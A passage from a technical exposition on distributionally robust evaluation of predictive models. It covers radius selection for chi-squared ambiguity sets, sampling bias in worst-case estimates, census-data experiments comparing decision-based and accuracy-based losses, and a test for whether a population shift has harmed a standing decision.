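| 4 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The last column is the square of the one before it, apart from rounding. A radius of 0.063 would have been enough in every quarter. Some of these radii reflect only chance, because the average of 90 independent days varies by about 0.1 standard deviations even if nothing has changed. That corresponds to a radius of 0.011, so quarters 1 and 5 aren't evidence of a shift.

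Six quarters are also weak evidence for a guarantee about the seventh. If the quarters are exchangeable, the seventh has a one in seven chance of being the worst so far. A backtest also can't include a kind of change that hasn't happened yet. The model for detecting self-harm described earlier became less precise from early 2017 to early 2019, so a backtest that stopped in 2016 would have missed the whole decline.

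A radius from a backtest applies only to the rule that produced the losses. Quarter 2 has a sufficient radius of 0, but its patients may have changed a great deal in ways that didn't hurt this rule and might have hurt another. The radius also reflects harm from shifts that reweighting can't describe, such as a new treatment that changes which patients benefit. It is then best read as a margin of safety, since it no longer measures how far the mix of patients moved.

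Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, goes further and trains a neural network to choose a new radius each day. The network learns from past forecast errors and aims for a radius that covers 90% of them. It also has a penalty for large radii and an incentive to improve the final decision. Guo tested it on a portfolio of 20 American shares, using 515 trading days after the training and validation periods:

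| Method | Average radius | Annual return | Average loss on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | none | −25.2% | 4.74% |
| One fixed radius | 35.4 | 27.5% | 2.66% |
| Learned radius | 24.3 | 26.3% | 2.64% |

The learned radius was smaller on average, but it did not clearly improve the decisions. It also covered only about 76% of the forecast errors, well short of the target. Guo attributes the low coverage to the incentives for a small radius and good returns, and suggests correcting the radius afterwards if coverage matters. Without the part of training that targets coverage, the radius collapsed to 1 and covered none of the errors, and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

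These are Wasserstein radii, measured in units of forecast error, so a value of 24 has no counterpart in a chi-squared ball. One test period for one portfolio is also weak evidence for learning a radius. But the failure without the coverage target is a useful warning for any backtest, because a developer who picks the radius that gives the best results has a reason to make it small.

### The loss curve and the breakdown radius

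An analyst can avoid committing to a single radius by plotting the worst-case loss against it. If the department has a tolerance, the most useful point on the curve is the breakdown radius, where the worst-case loss reaches that tolerance. For a classifier with an error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 20%, it is

$$\rho=\frac{(0.2-0.1)^2}{0.1\times0.9}=0.11 .$$

Judging a radius by the subgroups certain to be in the ball can understate how much the error rate could rise. At a radius of 0.11, the smallest such subgroup makes up 90% of the records. If the error rate in the full data is 10%, the rate in that subgroup can't exceed 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. But the ball also contains the population in which misclassified patients are twice as common and everyone else is slightly rarer, and there the error rate is 20%.

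For losses of different sizes, the mean replaces 0.1, the tolerance replaces 0.2 and the variance replaces the denominator. The five patients in the earlier example had a mean loss of 0.3 and a variance of 0.112, so a tolerance of 0.5 gives a breakdown radius of 0.36. If some weights have reached zero at that radius, the formula gives a conservative estimate, smaller than the true breakdown radius.

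If the Frank-Wolfe search misses the worst case, it errs in the other direction, and its curve reaches the tolerance at too large a radius. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so the true curve never falls as the radius grows. If the computed curve falls by more than sampling noise, the search has missed a worse case at the larger radius, and the analyst should reuse the weights found at the smaller one.

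We can interpret a breakdown radius by comparing it with changes that have already happened. The change in age bands above had a divergence of 0.07, which is close to the breakdown radius of 0.11, and age is only part of the change. But a change of 0.11 would double the error rate only if it went in the worst direction, and most changes don't, so the classifier isn't necessarily about to fail.

### Varying the radii separately

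With two radii, the curve becomes a grid. Return to the example of three days whose expected losses were 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20 with no shift within days. Suppose the worst cases within days are 0.17, 0.27 and 0.46 at ρ_ind = 0.5, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 at ρ_ind = 2. The overall worst cases are:

| | ρ_ind = 0 | ρ_ind = 0.5 | ρ_ind = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ_ξ = 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| ρ_ξ = 0.05 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.448 |
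| ρ_ξ = 0.25 | 0.220 | 0.360 | 0.508 |
| ρ_ξ = 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.385 | 0.553 |

In the first column only the mix of days changes, and in the first row only the patients within days change. In this department, changing the patients has a much larger effect. The two shifts also reinforce each other. Raising ρ_ξ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.029 when the patients stay the same, but 0.153 at ρ_ind = 2, because the shift within days has made the days more unequal.

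With a loss tolerance of 0.35, the breakdown point becomes a boundary across the grid of radii. With no shift within days, no change in the mix of days can reach the tolerance, since even the worst day has a loss of 0.25. At ρ_ind = 0.5, the rule breaks down at ρ_ξ = 0.17, and at ρ_ind = 2 it breaks down even with no change in the mix of days. A backtest on total loss also gives a boundary, because many pairs of radii are consistent with the same increase in loss. Choosing a point on it requires measurements of how days and patients have changed.

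A grid takes less computation than it seems to, because the slow searches within instances depend only on ρ_ind. The analyst runs them once for each value of ρ_ind, then applies the single-ball formula to the resulting list of losses for each value of ρ_ξ.

Equal radii at the two levels don't mean equally plausible changes. A radius of 0.25 for instances allows an evaluation to drop a fifth of the year's days, while the same radius for individuals allows it to drop a fifth of each day's patients. The radius for individuals needs extra care when some days have few patients. The largest possible divergence among three patients is 2, so at ρ_ind = 2 the worst case for a three-patient day could consist entirely of copies of one patient.

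### The cost of a wrong radius

If the radius is too small, the actual loss can exceed the reported worst case. For a single ball with a radius ρ at which every weight is still positive, the excess is at most √τ − √ρ standard deviations, where τ is the new population's true divergence from the records. In the backtest above, a radius of 0.0625 gives a worst case of 0.70. If the true divergence were 0.25, the loss could be as high as 0.90.

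For training, Li and colleagues derive a bound on the trained model's excess loss in the new population. One part of the bound is proportional to the distance between that population and the nearest distribution in the ball, so it falls as the radius grows. Another part is a penalty for caution, which rises with the radius. The rest doesn't depend on the radius. Their proof is for Wasserstein balls, and the penalty doesn't arise in an evaluation, because an evaluation leaves the model unchanged. If the radius is too large in an evaluation, the hospital may instead reject a useful model, or start to ignore a test that every model fails.

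Li and colleagues also compare DRO with robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can rise as the population moves away from the data. In their analysis, DRO does better if the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, while robust satisficing can do better if the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. Knowing the direction can also simplify evaluation. For example, a department that knows its patients will be older can reweight its records towards older patients and compute the loss directly, without searching over every other change of the same size.

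Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that a badly shaped set needs a large radius to include the true distribution, and so also includes many implausible ones. They use held-out data to find where a model's forecasts put too much or too little probability, then move the whole set to correct this. In simulations and a study of power outages, their method's decisions had lower regret than those from standard Wasserstein sets, including when the forecasting model had been retrained.

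Their method moves outcomes, which a chi-squared ball can't do, but the argument about shape still applies. A single ball large enough to allow a big change in the mix of patients also allows big changes in the mix of days. Using two radii partly fixes this, but within a day the ball still treats a change in age and a change in diagnosis alike.

### The published setting

Ren and colleagues used ρ_1 = n_j = 40 and ρ_2 = 6.25 for all their models. They chose these values to allow a significant departure from the data while still constraining the search. They don't specify which radius applies to which level, or how they scaled the divergence. Since ρ_1 equals the group size, it probably applies to individuals and ρ_2 to the instances, which in their case are the 50 American states.

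In the scaling used here, a radius of 40 would constrain nothing, because 40 individuals have a maximum divergence of 39. That would defeat the stated purpose. But Ren and colleagues took the routine that solves the single-ball problem from Staib and colleagues, in whose scaling the maximum for 40 individuals is 780. If they kept that scaling, the radii convert to

$$\rho_{\text{ind}}=\frac{2\times40}{40}=2,\qquad \rho_\xi=\frac{2\times6.25}{50}=0.25 .$$

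The round numbers support this reading. Assigning the radii the other way round would give 0.31 for individuals and 1.6 for states.

The conversion also assumes that each state's worst case reweights exactly 40 records. The experiments may have used more, because Ren and colleagues drew 15,000 groups of 40 from each state's data for one kind of training. If the search reweighted 400 records per state, the individual radius would be 0.2 instead of 2, and a group's share could rise from 10% to 23% instead of 52%. The values 2 and 0.25 are therefore likely but unconfirmed, and anyone repeating the experiments should check the scaling and the number of records in lasilab's GitHub code.

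If this reading is right, the setting allows far more change within states than between them. A single state's share of the total weight could rise from 2% to 9%, and the worst case would have an effective sample size of at least 40 states. Within a state, the effective sample size could be as low as about 13 people. If 5% of a state's records were of unemployed people, that share could rise to 36%, much more than an ordinary recession would cause. A government agency planning for the next few years would probably want a smaller individual radius, and would need to rerun the evaluation with it.

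## Sampling error and cases missing from the data

Even with sensible radii, the worst-case loss is an estimate, because another year of records from the same hospital would contain different patients. The hospital wants the worst case over a ball around P, the distribution that produced the records. Since P is unknown, the calculation uses a ball around the empirical distribution instead, which gives a plug-in estimate.

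### Why the estimate is too low on average

The dual formula, which gives the worst case as a minimum over a threshold η, shows the direction of the error. Write

$$G(\eta)=\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}$$

and let G_n(η) be the same expression with the average over the n recorded cases in place of the expectation. The true worst case is the minimum of G, and the plug-in estimate is the minimum of G_n. Averaging over all the samples that P could produce,

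$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\eta G_n(\eta)\Big]\;\le\;\min_\eta \mathbb{E}\big[G_n(\eta)\big]\;\le\;\min_\eta G(\eta).$$

The first step holds because the threshold is chosen to minimize the value for each sample, so the result is no higher than the value at any threshold fixed in advance. The second holds because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. Levy and colleagues use a version of the dual with a second multiplier, which needs only the first step.

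Suppose a rule fails on 1% of patients, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. By the zero-one formula, the true worst case at ρ = 2 is 0.01 + √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 0.15. A sample of 50 patients gives the following estimates:

| Failures among 50 patients | Probability | Estimated worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.32 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 0.40 or more |

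The average estimate is 0.096, about a third below the correct value of 0.15, even though the ordinary failure rate in these samples averages exactly 1%. No individual sample of 50 gives an estimate close to 0.15.

Levy and colleagues show that the bias is at most of order B√((1 + ρ)(log n)/n) for losses between 0 and B, and some yes-or-no losses come close to this limit. The bias shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n, if the losses are spread over their range without gaps. It is also small for yes-or-no losses when failures are common. For example, with 1,000 patients, a failure rate of 10% and ρ = 2, the bias is about 0.0006, while the standard error is 0.027.

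In their experiments on training image classifiers, the error from this bias became negligible with batches of only ten images. This is less reassuring for an evaluation, because training can succeed with a biased estimate if the bias affects all the candidate models similarly, but in an evaluation the estimate itself has to be accurate.

### Failures that the sample missed

The first row of the table is the most dangerous because a sample without failures gives a worst case of 0 at every radius. Reweighting cannot add a case that nobody recorded. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) states this limit for divergence balls in general.

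A confidence limit gives a more useful answer. If 50 patients include no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of samples. The worst-case failure rate never falls as the ordinary rate rises, so putting this limit into the zero-one formula gives an upper limit on the worst case, which is 0.39 at ρ = 2. With no failures among 1,000 patients, the worst-case limit is 0.08, and with none among 10,000 it is 0.025.

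Showing that the worst-case failure rate is low takes far more data than showing that the ordinary failure rate is low. At 95% confidence, showing that the ordinary rate is below 10% takes 29 patients with no failures, while showing the same for the worst case at ρ = 2 takes 654. For a limit of 1%, the numbers are 299 and about 60,500.

The difference arises because the zero-one formula is steep near zero. At ρ = 2, an error of 0.001 in the failure rate changes the worst case by about 0.002 when the rate is 20% and by 0.008 when it is 1%. Aigner-Horev and colleagues find the same effect in learning. If some classifier in the class under study makes no errors, learning one with an error rate of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, but keeping the worst-case error rate below ε takes on the order of ρ/ε² examples when ε is small compared with ρ.

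### Pearson and Neyman divergences

Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, studies how many cases are needed for the plug-in estimate to be within ε of the true worst case, whatever the unknown distribution. For an ordinary average of losses between −B and B, the number is of order (B/ε)². Apart from logarithmic factors, the same is true for the worst case over a ball defined by the Pearson chi-squared divergence, the one used here. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many cases. The number also rises with the radius ρ, roughly as (1 + ρ)(B/ε)². Li proves that no other estimation method can improve on the (B/ε)² rate.

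The Neyman divergence is the version of the chi-squared divergence with the new weights in the denominator. Ben-Tal and colleagues called it the "χ²-distance" in their 2011 draft. With this divergence, the number of cases needed depends on the unknown distribution and has no upper limit.

A Pearson chi-squared ball of radius ρ limits how common a reweighting can make a rare case. Suppose the reweighting raises a case's probability from a very small p to q. The divergence is then about q²/p, so q can't exceed about √(ρp). If the case has loss B and all others have loss 0, it adds about B√(ρp) to the worst-case expected loss. This reaches ε only if p is at least about ε²/(ρB²), so a sample of a few times ρ(B/ε)² cases will probably include any such case that could add ε or more.

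The Neyman divergence of the same change is about q/(1 − q), however small p is. At ρ = 2, any case that can happen at all can therefore rise to about two thirds of the population:

| Probability of failure | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing one | True worst case, Pearson | True worst case, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.151 | 0.673 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 0.014 | 0.667 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 0.001 | 0.667 |

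Li's proof uses a yes-or-no loss like this one. A sample of at most 1/(2p) cases contains no failures at least half the time, and the plug-in estimate is then 0. A better method can't solve this problem, because a sample without failures looks the same as one from a population where failure is impossible and the true worst case is 0.

Total variation and the Hellinger distance have the same defect as the Neyman divergence, unless one redefines the set to allow unseen cases. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of cases is finite but grows exponentially with B/ε. An analyst should therefore check which version of "chi-squared" a paper or software package uses.

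Li's results describe how the number of cases needed grows, but they are of little use for planning a study because the constants in the proof are so large. For losses between −1 and 1, an accuracy of 0.1 would require more than four million cases. In the earlier example with a 10% failure rate, 1,000 cases were enough for a standard error of 0.027.

### Few instances and small instances

The two-level method of Ren and colleagues has two sources of sampling error, because the recorded instances and the individuals within each one are both samples.

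The number of instances limits how well the evaluation can assess shifts between them. Suppose the instances are ten hospitals, and the rule has a loss of 1 at a kind of hospital that makes up 10% of all hospitals and a loss of 0 elsewhere. A random sample of ten hospitals misses that kind 35% of the time, and the estimated worst case is then 0, while the true worst case at ρ_ξ = 0.25 is 0.25. Recording a million patients at each of the ten hospitals wouldn't help, and neither would a larger ρ_ξ, because it only allows more weight to move among the same ten.

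Even if the data include every kind of hospital, having few instances makes the estimate imprecise. The square-root formula multiplies √ρ_ξ by the standard deviation of the instance losses. If those losses are roughly normal, the standard error of this standard deviation is about 24% of its value with ten instances and 10% with fifty.

Small instances cause an error in the opposite direction, because chance differences between them look like real ones. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% every day, so reweighting the days can't raise it. With 40 patients a day, the recorded daily error rates still have a standard deviation of 0.047. At ρ_ξ = 0.25, with no shift within days, the estimated worst case is therefore about 0.124 instead of 0.10. With 10 patients a day, it is about 0.147. Recording more days doesn't remove this error.

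For a separable loss, one can subtract the variance expected from chance before applying the formula. If the daily error rates have a variance of 0.0040 and chance accounts for 0.0023, the real variance is about 0.0017. The increase at ρ_ξ = 0.25 then falls from 0.032 to about 0.021. One can also pool similar days into larger instances, but this hides any real differences between them.

When patients within days can shift too, the two errors pull against each other. Return to the rule that fails on 1% of patients, and suppose every day has 40 patients from the same population. At ρ_ind = 2, the true worst case is 0.151 for any ρ_ξ, because the days don't differ. With a very large number of recorded days, the estimates are:

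| ρ_ξ | Estimated worst case | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.089 | 0.151 |
| 0.25 | 0.154 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.151 |

At ρ_ξ = 0, only the downward bias within days remains. As ρ_ξ grows, the outer step puts more weight on days that happened to include a failure, which pushes the estimate up. The close agreement at 0.25 is a coincidence. A clinician who examined the heavily weighted days would find no real difference between them and the other days.

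### Checks on the estimate

Held-out data can reveal the downward bias as well as overfitting in the model. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, splits the sample and uses the dual to correct the bias when learning whom to treat. A similar split works for evaluating a fixed rule with a single ball. Choose the threshold η on one half of the held-out cases, and let s be the square root of the average of (ℓ_i − η)₊² in that half. Then use the m cases in the other half to compute

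$$U=\eta+\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho}}{2}\left(s+\frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\right).$$

For any η and any positive s chosen without looking at the second half, the expected value of U is at least the true worst case. On average, U is therefore too high and the plug-in estimate is too low, so a small gap between them suggests that the bias is small.

For example, the five patients from the earlier sections give η = 0.171 and s = 0.342 at ρ = 2. If five new patients have losses of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then U is 0.723, and the plug-in estimate for the new patients is 0.717. With so few patients, both numbers could be far from the truth, and neither can account for a kind of failure that is absent from both halves of the data.

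A confidence interval should come from resampling whole instances, in this case days, because patients who arrive on the same day aren't independent. The analyst draws as many days as the records contain, with replacement, keeps each day's patients together, and recomputes the worst case. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval. The slow search within each day needs to run only once, since its result doesn't depend on the other days. If neighbouring days resemble each other, as during an influenza peak, resampling whole weeks or months is better.

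Resampling, like the estimate itself, cannot account for failures missing from the data. If the 50 patients in the earlier example include one failure, the worst case at ρ = 2 is 0.22 and the resampling interval runs from 0 to 0.40. The resampled values average 0.17, and their distance below 0.22 is a rough estimate of the bias. But if the 50 patients include no failures, every resample gives a worst case of 0, so the interval contains only 0. The analyst then needs to use the confidence limit on the failure rate, which gave a worst case of 0.39.

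It also helps to repeat the calculation without the most heavily weighted cases, to see how much the result depends on them. In the example of three days with inner worst cases of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, removing the third day lowers the overall worst case from 0.508 to 0.275, so nearly half the result depends on that day. With 1,000 patients and ten failures, removing one failure lowers the worst case at ρ = 2 only from 0.151 to 0.143.

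A large drop is a reason to check the records of those cases for errors, such as a wrongly coded outcome, and to look for more cases like them. If the records are correct, the analyst should still report the original figure, because these may be the patients for whom the rule is dangerous.

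## What experiments on United States census data found

The two-level method is slower than a single-ball calculation, so it is worth using only if a search on regret finds different populations from a search on the error rate or cross-entropy. Ren and colleagues tested whether it does on US census records.

### Tasks and models

The experiments use three prediction tasks: whether a person is employed, whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and how much they earn in dollars. In each task, a hypothetical decision maker wants to offer a limited programme to people who are out of work or have low incomes. Each of the 50 states is an instance, and each decision concerns a group of 40 people from one state.

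The experiments used 300 models, two for each combination of 50 states and three tasks. One model in each pair was trained with an ordinary loss and the other with a decision-aware loss. The ordinary loss was cross-entropy for the two yes-or-no tasks and mean squared error for income in dollars. The decision-aware loss, Smart Predict-then-Optimize (SPO), penalises predictions according to the regret of the decisions they lead to. The employment models were logistic regressions, and the income models were small neural networks.

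Ren and colleagues then searched for each model's worst case in all 50 states, so a model trained on data from Texas was also tested on people from Vermont, even before any reweighting. With 300 models and five losses per task, this gives 300 × 50 × 5 = 75,000 worst cases across all tasks. They report 75,000 for each task, but 100 models per task would give 25,000.

### The losses compared

| Loss | What it measures | Tasks |
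|---|---|---|
| Top-k | regret in the number of people in need who get one of k places | all |
| Knapsack | the same, but each person has a cost and the total cost is limited | all |
| Fairness | inequality between racial groups in the chance that a person in need gets a place | all |
| Utility | regret in a measure of welfare based on income | income in dollars |
| Misclassification | share of people the model classifies wrongly | yes-or-no tasks |
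| Cross-entropy | penalty for giving the true outcome a low probability | yes-or-no tasks |
| Squared error | squared distance between predicted and true income | income in dollars |

In the knapsack problem, a person's cost is proportional to their years of education, so the budget covers more people if they have less schooling. Top-k is the special case in which everyone costs the same.

The fairness loss measures how unequally the top-k allocation serves people in need across racial groups. It is the Gini coefficient of the shares of people in need in each racial group who got a place, and it is 0 when the shares are all equal. If two groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the coefficient is 0.3. This loss isn't a regret, because it doesn't compare the allocation with the best possible one. It is also noisy in groups of 40, where a racial group may have only one person in need and therefore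 a share of either 0 or 1.

The utility loss uses the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies people's incomes together. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those incomes, so the same amount of money adds more to welfare when it goes to poorer people. An extra $1,000 raises the logarithm of a $10,000 income by 0.095 and that of a $100,000 income by 0.01.

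The last three losses in the table are separable. Ren and colleagues call them "decision-blind" and the other four "decision-based".

### How much of one worst case another loss finds

To compare two losses, the researchers found the worst distribution for the first and measured the second on it. They drew 200 states from this distribution and 4,000 groups from each state, then averaged the second loss over the groups. They divided this average by the second loss's value under its own worst distribution. A result of 100% means that the first loss's worst distribution is as bad for the second loss as the second's own. In the earlier example with patients a, b and c, the worst distribution for cross-entropy gave a regret of 0.34, and the worst-case regret was 0.50, so the result would be 68%.

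Their main example uses models trained with cross-entropy to predict incomes above $50,000. The shift that was worst for misclassification produced only 14% of the worst-case top-k loss. They conclude that an organisation judging an allocation by the model's accuracy could badly underestimate the harm from a shift.

The published heat maps contain many more comparisons. The table below gives the percentage of the worst-case top-k loss that each of the other searches found, with 95% intervals:

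| Task and training loss | Knapsack | Fairness | Misclassification | Cross-entropy or squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, cross-entropy | 93 ± 0.3 | 67 ± 1.1 | 11 ± 0.6 | 68 ± 1.5 |
| Employment, SPO | 77 ± 5.4 | 9 ± 3.9 | 33 ± 3.8 | 10 ± 4.6 |
| Income above $50,000, cross-entropy | 91 ± 0.4 | 78 ± 2.5 | 14 ± 0.7 | 85 ± 3.1 |
| Income above $50,000, SPO | 93 ± 1.5 | 47 ± 4.5 | 24 ± 2.5 | 45 ± 5.2 |
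| Income in dollars, squared error | 79 ± 0.5 | 53 ± 0.7 | – | 64 ± 0.9 |
| Income in dollars, SPO | 77 ± 0.4 | 52 ± 0.5 | – | 51 ± 1.3 |

Cross-entropy does much better than misclassification in three of the four yes-or-no settings. For the income models behind the 14% figure, a search on cross-entropy found 85% of the worst-case top-k loss and 92% of the worst-case knapsack loss. But for employment models trained with SPO, it found only 10% of the worst-case top-k loss. One likely reason is that SPO trains a model to produce good decisions without requiring its outputs to be accurate probabilities, so cross-entropy may be a poor measure of how such a model ranks people.

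Some pairs of losses have similar worst-case shifts. In all four yes-or-no settings, the worst-case shift for cross-entropy produced 85% to 98% of the worst-case unfairness, even though cross-entropy takes no account of race. Top-k and knapsack also have similar worst-case shifts in most of these settings. They differ when the outcome is income in dollars. For models trained with squared error, the worst-case shift for top-k gave only 48% (± 0.8) of the worst-case knapsack loss. Changing the cost of each person can therefore change which shifts are dangerous, even when the predictions and the people stay the same.

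When income was measured in dollars, the worst-case distribution for squared error was a poor guide to worst-case fairness and welfare. For models trained with squared error, it produced 30% (± 1.0) of the worst-case fairness loss and 31% (± 0.7) of the worst-case utility loss. For models trained with SPO, the figures were 22% (± 0.9) and 26% (± 0.7).

Comparisons in the other direction are hard to interpret because Ren and colleagues transformed the separable losses to suit their algorithm. They took the logarithm of the squared error, and on that scale every search appeared to find at least 97% of its worst case. If the worst mean squared error were that of a $100,000 mistake, a search that reached 98% of the worst case on the logarithmic scale would have found only about 63% of the original squared error.

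### Who gains weight

Ren and colleagues also plotted the weights on individual people in single states. In the worst case for cross-entropy, the weight goes to people the model is confidently wrong about, meaning employed people it rates as very likely to be unemployed and unemployed people it rates as very likely to be employed. In the worst case for squared error, a person's weight rises with the distance between their predicted and true income.

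Under the fairness loss, non-white unemployed people with high scores and white employed people with high scores gained most of the weight in the plotted state. The rule correctly gives places to the first group but mistakenly gives the remaining places to the second, so some white unemployed people with lower scores miss out.

This happens only when both kinds of people are present. Suppose there are ten places and fifteen people, ranked by score from highest to lowest: five non-white unemployed people, five white employed people, and five white unemployed people. Every non-white unemployed person gets a place and no white unemployed person does, so the Gini coefficient is 0.5. Without the white employed people, the white unemployed people would get the other five places and the coefficient would be 0. A search for high cross-entropy would not favor adding the non-white unemployed people,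 because the model correctly predicts that they are unemployed.

Under the utility loss, a large prediction error matters only if it changes who gets money. If someone earns $300,000 and the model predicts $150,000, the squared error is huge, but they wouldn't receive assistance at either income. The search instead favours groups that combine many poor people with better-off people whose predicted incomes are very low. The better-off people then receive money that would have done more good elsewhere.

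These plots each show one state and one model, so they explain how the losses can diverge without measuring how often each pattern occurs.

### A problem with the misclassification results

For the income models, the heat map shows that the misclassification rate in the worst case for cross-entropy is only 24% of its maximum. This is surprisingly low, because that worst case puts extra weight on people the model gets wrong. Suppose such a model normally misclassifies 20% of people. At ρ_ind = 2, the likely radius in these experiments, the zero-one formula gives a worst-case error rate of 77%, and 24% of that is 18%, which is lower than the original error rate.

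The heat maps label this loss "acc". If the computation behind them maximised accuracy instead of misclassification, that would explain the numbers. With the same 20% error rate, the highest possible accuracy in the ball is 100% and the lowest is 23%. The population with the most mistakes would then score about 23% of the maximum, close to the 24% in the heat map.

The 14% figure would also be easier to explain if the search actually found people whom the model classifies correctly, because their top-k loss should be low. The worst case for misclassification should usually be bad for top-k as well, unless nearly all the mistakes are of one kind. Someone wrongly predicted to be in need has a higher score than anyone wrongly predicted not to be, so in a group with many people of both kinds, the places will tend to go to the wrong people.

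This is an inference from the published numbers, and the authors' code should settle it. Ren and colleagues correctly define the loss in their text as one minus accuracy. If the search used accuracy instead, the strong result for each loss on its own worst case wouldn't reveal the error, because a search that maximised accuracy would also score highest on accuracy. Until someone checks, the results for cross-entropy and squared error are better evidence than the 14%. They still support the claim that separable losses can miss harmful shifts, but the amount missed ranges from 15% to 90% of the worst-case top-k loss.

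### How strong the evidence is

In every heat map, each loss was highest under its own worst case. This result, which Ren and colleagues emphasise, follows almost by construction, because each search was for the population that maximises that loss. It is still a mild check on the algorithm, because the top-k search would clearly have failed if the cross-entropy search had found a higher top-k loss, and no such case appears in the averages. Smaller failures could remain, and they would make the percentages too high, because the loss used as the denominator would be smaller than the true worst case.

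A more serious gap is that the heat maps, like the comparison with IPOPT, omit the losses without any reweighting. If the ordinary top-k loss were 0.30 and the worst case 0.50, a result of 14% of the worst case would be 0.07, well below the loss with no shift. Without this baseline, one can't tell whether a population that is bad for cross-entropy is worse than usual for the allocation.

The percentages also depend on the radii, and the study used only one pair. At radius zero, every search returns the original data and every percentage is 100. The individual radius, which was likely 2, allows very large changes within a state, so the losses could agree much more closely under a smaller shift. The narrow intervals reflect differences among 50 models, all tested on the same states at the same radii, so they don't cover this uncertainty.

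The experiments used computed shifts and invented allocation problems. No state runs a programme that chooses among 40 random residents, and the study didn't check whether the worst cases it found resembled any real change, such as a recession. The results show that the choice of loss can greatly affect the result of a worst-case search, but not how often relying on accuracy would have misled a hospital or agency.

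### Training against worst-case regret

Ren and colleagues suggest that training models for robust accuracy may not make the decisions based on them robust. They didn't train any robust models, so they are extrapolating from the behaviour of ordinary ones. In *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization*, Yamao, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on worst-case regret.

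They deal with two sources of error in the quantities that a model has to predict, such as the costs in an optimisation problem. The recorded costs may contain measurement errors, so they define a set of plausible values around each recorded cost vector and train on the largest regret in that set. The distribution may also shift, so they use a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of costs given the features. In both cases, each training step finds the worst case, holds it fixed, and adjusts the model to reduce the regret there.

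Yamao and colleagues report that their method gives lower regret and more stable solutions than existing robust methods of this kind. Their ball can include costs that never occurred in the data, so evaluating the trained model with a chi-squared ball would test it against a different kind of change from the one it was trained for.

### Testing whether a shift has harmed a decision

Once data from the new population arrive, an organisation can ask whether the shift that actually happened did any harm. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, developed a test for this called RADAR. It applies to a single decision that stays in place for a long time, such as a division of a city into police zones. They assume that the planners' general objective is known but that the weights they gave to its parts are not. The test has three steps:

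1. Find weights that make the existing decision optimal for the old data.
2. With these weights and half of the new data, find the best decision for current conditions.
3. On the other half, estimate how much worse the existing decision is, and reject it if the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance by more than sampling error can explain.

In one experiment, a shop divides its capacity among clothing, footwear and accessories, and images of products stand in for customers' demand. Zheng and colleagues created a harmless shift by changing the kinds of clothing in demand while keeping the three shares fixed. They also created a harmful shift that changed the best allocation but hardly changed the cost of the existing one. The figures below are for the largest shifts they report in detail, over 50 repetitions at a 5% significance level:

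| Test | Rejections after harmless shift | Rejections after harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Change in the average image | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the images | 100% | 66% |
| Increase in the cost of the existing decision | 6% | 4% |

The general test for any change detected the harmful shift about as often as RADAR, but it also raised an alarm every time the shift was harmless. The test on cost missed the harmful shift because the existing allocation cost about the same as before, although a better one had become available. RADAR missed the harmful shift about a third of the time. When the shift was smaller, 60% of the way from the original shares to the new ones, RADAR missed it 62% of the time.

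Zheng and colleagues also applied the test to the plan that grouped Atlanta's 78 police patrol areas into six zones from December 2011 to March 2019. The planners wanted to balance workload and response times. With a tolerance of 20%, RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a test for any change in the data raised one at every date from the start. Earlier work found that the variance in workload across zones rose by about 18% in 2017. The plan that replaced the old zones in 2019 cut the workload imbalance by 43% and response times for urgent calls by 5.8%.

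The timing is encouraging, but this is only one city, and the success of a new plan in 2019 doesn't prove that a much better one was available in 2016. Testing repeatedly over the years also raises the chance of a false alarm, and Zheng and colleagues leave a formal correction for future work. Even with more data, the test can't determine whether the old decision needs to change if several sets of weights explain it and it is acceptable under some but not others.

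RADAR's gap also differs from the decision loss in the census study. The decision loss compares an action with the best one in hindsight, so it includes harm that no model could have prevented. Suppose two patients compete for one place, each has an independent 50% chance of needing it, and their records don't indicate who does. The expected decision loss is 0.25 under any rule. RADAR compares the existing decision with the best one possible before the outcomes are known, so its gap here would be zero.

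## When the worst case found is the wrong one, and what to use instead

A worst-case calculation can be numerically correct, with sensible radii and plenty of data, and still describe a population that nobody needs to worry about. For example, most of the weight may go to people who were unlucky, or to records with typing errors. Examining the most heavily weighted cases often reveals the problem, and using a different ambiguity set can often avoid it.

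### Selecting bad luck

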